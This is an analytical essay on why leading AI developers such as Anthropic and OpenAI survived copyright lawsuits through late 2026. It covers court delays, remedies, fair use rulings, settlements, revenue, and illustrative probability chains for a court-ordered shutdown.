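At least six things could explain why the leading developers survived: slow courts, a law that makes destruction a last resort, early fair use rulings, settlements, government support and fast-growing revenue. All six were in place by late 2026, so their effects are hard to separate. Their timing helps, because some arrived only after Anthropic, the most exposed of the leading developers, had escaped the greatest danger.

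### Slow courts and short-lived models

By 15 February 2026, judges around the world had issued only seven decisions on AI training in 107 copyright suits, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of AI copyright lawsuits* (2026). New suits arrived faster than rulings: ChatGPT Is Eating the World counted 85 American suits later that month and 139 on 31 August. Morrison Foerster's *AI trends for 2026 copyright litigation* (2026) predicted that the year was unlikely to bring final answers, and it had not brought any by early December.

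Developers release new models much faster than courts resolve lawsuits. According to Axios, if Judge Stein sends the Times case to trial, the trial could start in 2027, more than three years after the newspaper sued. The authors' claims in the same litigation seem to cover only models that OpenAI has since superseded.

But delay did not protect everyone. Ross closed about a year into its case because it could not afford to keep fighting. Anthropic's case moved quickly, with a trial date less than sixteen months after the authors sued. A developer that replaces a model also still owes damages for books it copied in 2021. Slow courts help explain why no judge has ordered a leading model offline, but not why no leading developer went bankrupt.

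### Destruction as a last resort

Judges can choose a milder remedy than destroying a model, and the test for an injunction favours a company with millions of users who have no part in the dispute. The outcome so far fits those rules, but no American judge has had to apply them to a leading developer after a defeat on training, because there has been no such defeat. The nearest evidence is Judge Lee's refusal of a preliminary injunction over Claude and the Munich order against OpenAI, which covered the lyrics of nine songs.

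Judges have moved quickly against smaller companies. Wizzgo, a French service that recorded television programmes online, launched in May 2008. *Lost in the Clouds* (Lerner and Rafert, 2015), a study of copyright rulings and investment, reports that a Paris court issued a series of injunctions from that August and awarded the broadcasters more than €440,000. Wizzgo and similar French services stopped operating. Wizzgo mostly recorded those broadcasters' programmes, so the injunctions against copying them in effect closed it.

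### Two early fair use rulings

The leading developers had already survived more than two and a half years of lawsuits when Judges Alsup and Chhabria ruled in June 2025, so those rulings can't explain their survival up to then. The rulings mattered afterwards because Alsup's confined Anthropic's trial to the pirated library, and the law firm Morrison Foerster saw a judicial consensus forming that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative.

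The protection is limited, though. White & Case's *Two California District Judges Rule That Using Books to Train AI* noted that both judges thought different economic evidence could have changed the result. Bloomberg's *AI Fair Use Loss to Meta Shows Copyright Plaintiffs How to Win* (2025) described Chhabria's opinion as a roadmap for future plaintiffs. The Times now argues that the authors in those cases failed to show that the models' output competed with their books, but that its own evidence does show competition.

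Outside groups have given Stein further reasons to depart from the California rulings. Copyright Alliance (2026) argued in a brief that a robust market for training licences already exists, and that the Supreme Court's Warhol decision undermines the older cases the developers rely on. Rijo reported that the Wikimedia Foundation, which supported neither side, thought training the models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably was not. If Stein agreed, OpenAI could keep its models but would have to change or license its search feature.

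### Why both sides settle

A copyright owner who closes a developer loses a possible customer and may have to queue with the other creditors. Some invented probabilities for the Anthropic case show why a payment suited both sides. Suppose a trial had a 5 per cent chance of ending in the ordinary maximum for the 482,460 listed books, a 75 per cent chance of ending in the minimum, and a 20 per cent chance of ending in nothing:

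(0.05 × $14.5 billion) + (0.75 × $362 million) + (0.20 × $0) ≈ $1.0 billion

On those numbers, Anthropic paid 50% more to settle than it would have paid on average at trial. Settling would still have been sensible, because the worst result could have ruined the company. The owners avoided a one in five chance of getting nothing.

*Market Design for AI* (2026) identifies uncertainty as a further pressure, arguing that developers and creators have little guidance in advance if legality depends on the facts of each case or on the judge. That uncertainty can also prolong a case when each side believes it will win. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI accused the Times of pursuing "an undeserved payday", and CJR's *Lawsuit or License?* (2025) reported two new suits against OpenAI and Microsoft in a single day.

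Anthropic's settlement also isn't a separate reason that Anthropic survived. The company settled because it was in danger, and it could settle only because it had the money.

### Government support

The US Justice Department filed its brief for OpenAI on 3 September 2026. The department argued that the public benefit of training large language models offsets any competitive harm to publishers, according to Axios. The brief came more than a year after the two California rulings and a year after Anthropic agreed to its settlement, so it cannot have influenced them.

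Other official support has been lukewarm. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) quotes a British government report that was unsure whether "reforms to copyright would secure significant investment" in AI, and describes institutional reluctance to legislate too early. In the United States, Anthropic was fighting the government in court after the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*.

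Government support is the weakest of the six explanations for what has happened so far.

### Revenue against liabilities

Anthropic's finances show how quickly a developer could outgrow a liability. The company filed its *Form S-1* (2026) on 26 October, before a planned sale of shares to the public. Its revenue was $33.2 billion in the nine months to September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Of that, $17 billion came in the last three months, more than in the previous two quarters together.

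The growth rate in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026* (2026) implies that Anthropic's revenue was about $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, when it agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors. A year later, Anthropic took in $1.5 billion in revenue about every eight days.

Anthropic has also kept most of the money it raised from investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that it had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand. The table compares that cash with the $13 billion Anthropic raised in September 2025. The two measures differ slightly because the $13 billion excludes money the company already had. The claims over news articles are against OpenAI and appear only for scale.

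| Payment or possible award | Amount | Share of $13 billion (2025) | Share of $131 billion (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' settlement | $1.5 billion | 12% | 1% |
| Music publishers' claim against Anthropic | $3 billion | 23% | 2% |
| Minimum award for 10.8 million news articles | $8.1 billion | 62% | 6% |
| Ordinary maximum for 482,460 books | $14.5 billion | 112% | 11% |
| Wilful maximum for the same books | $72.4 billion | 557% | 55% |
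| Ordinary maximum for 10.8 million news articles | $324 billion | 2,492% | 247% |

Congress fixed the range of statutory damages per work, so the maximum for past copying does not rise as the defendant grows. An award that would have used up all the new money in 2025 would have taken about a ninth of the cash a year later.

Licence fees are smaller still. If one company had paid for all 99 deals on Rob Kelly's list, and each had been as large as News Corp's, it would have owed about $5 billion a year. That is 6 per cent of Anthropic's annualised sales by the end of October, which were $81 billion when projected from about one month's sales.

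Anthropic's copyright settlement with authors was small compared with its computing commitments. The company had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing capacity and its infrastructure, EconoTimes reported. That is about 600 times the settlement. About $70.7 billion was due within twelve months, and some contracts required payment even if the company used less capacity than it had reserved.

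Those commitments also weaken the argument that money is a protection, because they tie up more than half of the cash. Anthropic told investors that it made an adjusted profit in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026), but 24/7 Wall St. listed an operating loss of $567 million for the same quarter. If sales fell, the company would still have huge fixed bills and less money to pay a judgment.

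Potential liabilities have grown too. The music publishers' first suit against Anthropic, in October 2023, covered around 500 works, or $75 million at the maximum statutory damages for wilful infringement. *Dream machine* (2026) puts their later claim at $3 billion, which is the maximum for 20,000 works. The sum at stake has therefore grown fortyfold, more than Anthropic's revenue grew over the last year, though over a longer period.

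Money therefore explains the position in late 2026 better than the position in August 2025, when Anthropic settled.

### Multiplying the steps

Most of these explanations lower the chance of a different step on the way to a shutdown. Fair use rulings and slow courts make it less likely that a developer is liable for training by a given date. The rules on remedies make a shutdown order less likely after a finding of liability. Appeals, money and willing plaintiffs make it less likely that such an order takes lasting effect. A forecast has to multiply these probabilities:

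P(shutdown) = P(liable by the deadline) × P(shutdown order, if liable) × P(no stay, settlement or retraining, if ordered)

With illustrative values of 30, 10 and 20 per cent:

0.30 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.006, or 0.6 per cent

These are not estimates from any study. Changing them shows how much the answer depends on each one.

| Assumption | Liable | Shutdown order | No way out | Chance of a shutdown |
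|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 30% | 10% | 20% | 0.6% |
| Liability twice as likely | 60% | 10% | 20% | 1.2% |
| Liability certain | 100% | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Shutdown orders three times as likely | 30% | 30% | 20% | 1.8% |
| A stay, settlement or retraining always fails | 30% | 10% | 100% | 3% |
| Every step twice as likely | 60% | 20% | 40% | 4.8% |
| Every step half as likely | 15% | 5% | 10% | 0.075% |

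Even if a developer were certain to lose on training, the chance of a shutdown would be only 2 per cent. To get above 10 per cent, a forecaster would have to give the three steps probabilities of something like 60, 50 and 35 per cent. A headline such as "How copyright lawsuits could kill OpenAI" mentions the lawsuits and the shutdown but not the steps between them. A reader who thinks the Times has a 30 per cent chance of winning can easily assume that a shutdown is just as likely, and be wrong by a factor of 50.

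There is a little evidence on each step. American judges had decided three cases on AI training by July 2026 and ruled against the developer in one, so 30 per cent for liability isn't unreasonable. Neither that ruling nor the Munich one included an order to shut down a service. The Italian order that took ChatGPT offline ended after about four weeks, when OpenAI changed its practices.

The method has weaknesses. The chain describes one route in one case. A ruinous award is another route, and if it added 0.3 per cent the total would be 0.9 per cent. Many defendants also face suits. If ten developers each had a 0.6 per cent risk and the cases were independent, the chance that at least one shut down would be 5.8 per cent:

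1 − 0.994¹⁰ ≈ 0.058

The cases are not independent, because one Supreme Court decision could affect them all.

Multiplying probabilities can also make almost any outcome look improbable if a forecaster adds enough steps. Before Alsup ruled in June 2025, someone might have given a 50 per cent chance that he would reject fair use for the pirated library, a 40 per cent chance that he would then certify a class, and a 20 per cent chance that Anthropic would then pay more than $1 billion within three months. The product is 4 per cent, and all three things happened. Each probability has to be conditional on the earlier steps, because a judge who has just read damaging evidence and found a developer liable is more likely than an average judge to choose a harsh remedy.

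### Choosing comparable companies

Forecasters who cited Napster and those who cited Google Books used different *reference classes*, the sets of past cases they treated as comparable. The defendant's size and the share of its business under attack distinguish the two classes fairly well.

| Company | What the plaintiffs attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Napster | The whole business | Closed |
| Wizzgo | The whole business | Closed |
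| Aereo, which streamed broadcast television | The whole business | Lost in the Supreme Court in 2014 and closed |
| Ross | The whole business | Closed during the suit |
| Save.tv and Shift.tv, German online video recorders | The whole business | Still operating in 2015 |
| Udio | The whole business | Operating, without downloads |
| Suno | The whole business | Operating, with replacement models |
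| Sony, over Betamax | One product | Won |
| Google, over Google Books | One product | Won |
| Cablevision, a cable company | One feature | Lost in 2007, won on appeal in 2008 |
| Meta, over Llama | One product | Won on training |

Four of the eight companies whose whole business was at stake closed, and none of the other four did. A forecaster who started from the first group would have begun near 50 per cent. The second group suggests a much lower figure, but four cases without a closure do not prove that the risk is zero. A standard correction for small samples adds one closure and one survival to the count:

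(0 + 1) / (4 + 2) ≈ 17 per cent

That is still far higher than the 0.6 per cent from the chain, mostly because four cases are too few to establish much. The list is also a poor sample, since people remember dramatic lawsuits better than quiet settlements.

OpenAI and Anthropic depend on the technology that the plaintiffs attack, as Napster did. But like Google, they can pay for years of litigation, and most of what their customers do with the product infringes nothing. Money and lawful uses seem to have mattered more than dependence on one product, since Suno and Udio depended on theirs and stayed in business. Suno and Udio also found copyright owners willing to license music to them, while Ross found no willing licensor.

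For a small music generator, the illustrative chain of probabilities might be 40 per cent for liability, 30 per cent for a shutdown order and 60 per cent for having no way to avoid closing. Multiplied together, these give 7.2 per cent, twelve times the starting figure. The forecasts of ruin would have been much better if they had been about companies like this instead of OpenAI.

Larger developers also take a risk similar to Aereo's if they rely on Alsup's ruling. Lerner and Rafert note that Aereo located in New York and designed its service around the appeals ruling for Cablevision, and then lost in the Supreme Court.

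### Legal risk and investment

Litigation could hold back an industry by frightening investors, even if it closed no companies. Lerner and Rafert tested this with the same Cablevision case. Cablevision had planned a video recorder that stored customers' programmes on the company's own servers. In August 2008 the Second Circuit held that this did not infringe copyright, which reassured investors in other companies that store customers' files.

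The study compared venture capital investment in American and European cloud-computing companies before and after the ruling. This difference-in-differences design assumes that investment in the two regions would have moved in parallel without the ruling. The data covered 243 companies, and the main analysis ran from 2006 to 2010. Cloud computing's share of technology investment rose by about 2.6 percentage points more in the United States than in Europe. From this result and alternative versions of the model, Lerner and Rafert estimated $728 million to $1.3 billion of extra American investment over two and a half years.

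Several checks support a real effect:

- Shares in 25 listed companies with cloud businesses rose by 1.2 to 1.4 per cent more than expected over the two days around the appeals ruling.
- Investment rose significantly in companies that store customers' files, which the ruling protected most, but not in companies that sell ready-made software.
- Internet companies in general showed no similar rise.

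The European comparison is weaker. Quarterly investment in European cloud companies averaged only $7 million before the ruling, against $131 million in the United States, so a few deals could change the European figures substantially. Lerner and Rafert also found that rulings against online recorders reduced investment in France and Germany. But French cloud companies had received no venture capital in the three years before the Wizzgo ruling and received a little afterwards, so the reported reduction of about $16 million is a shortfall compared with the rest of Europe.

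The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group that filed a brief supporting OpenAI in 2026, helped fund the study. The association benefits from the study's conclusion, although its funding does not make the results wrong.

Generative AI shows no obvious sign of the same effect. Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026, while the music publishers were still suing it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). In its IPO filing, Anthropic tells investors that courts have not "authoritatively resolved" how copyright applies to training, as reported in ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld's *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (2026). Investors who knew the risk thought the likely returns outweighed it.

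Investors might have put even more money in without the lawsuits, and the start-ups most likely to suffer are those that never raised any. The investors Lerner and Rafert interviewed feared lawsuits from content owners and thought licences took too much effort to get. Record companies had sued Napster's investors personally, in effect for controlling the company, and those investors settled for a sum that one estimate put at nine figures.

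Nobody appears to have published a study of how share prices responded to the AI copyright rulings. Such a study would be difficult because OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares in June 2025, and a copyright ruling is minor news for a company as large as Meta. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) explains that the usual method, comparing a share price with an industry index, can mislead because bad news for one company can raise its rivals' shares. When Intel's bad news lifted AMD, an index containing AMD was no longer a neutral benchmark for Intel. A ruling against one AI developer could likewise lower its rivals' share prices by setting a precedent, or raise them by weakening a competitor.

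### The trial that Anthropic avoided

The best argument against all of these explanations is that the developers may have been lucky. If litigation had shut them down, people could have explained that just as easily. There are too few cases to separate the effects of six causes, and the largest case is undecided.

The trial that Alsup ordered would have covered damages "including for willfulness", as Copyright Alliance's *ICYMI* quoted the order. If the jury had awarded the ordinary maximum of $14.5 billion in December 2025, most accounts of AI and copyright would now describe the 2023 forecasts as correct, although the law and the other five conditions would have been the same.

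Anthropic might have survived that verdict too. The parties had capped the appeal bond at $5 billion, and an appeal as long as Ross's would have lasted into 2027. By October 2026 Anthropic's cash was nine times the award. But that cash came from investors, and the argument that the company had enough money to survive assumes they would have kept backing it with a $14.5 billion judgment unpaid.

Evidence in the Times case could still produce a harsher result. In unsealed court documents, a Microsoft director calls the use of news articles "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions", according to Law360's *'Astonishing Theft': Microsoft, OpenAI Staff Reckoned With AI*. Microsoft and OpenAI employees had acknowledged for years that AI tools trained on journalism would probably replace publishers. The publishers can use such messages to argue that the models harm their market and that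 the copying was wilful, which raises the first probability in the chain and the size of any award.
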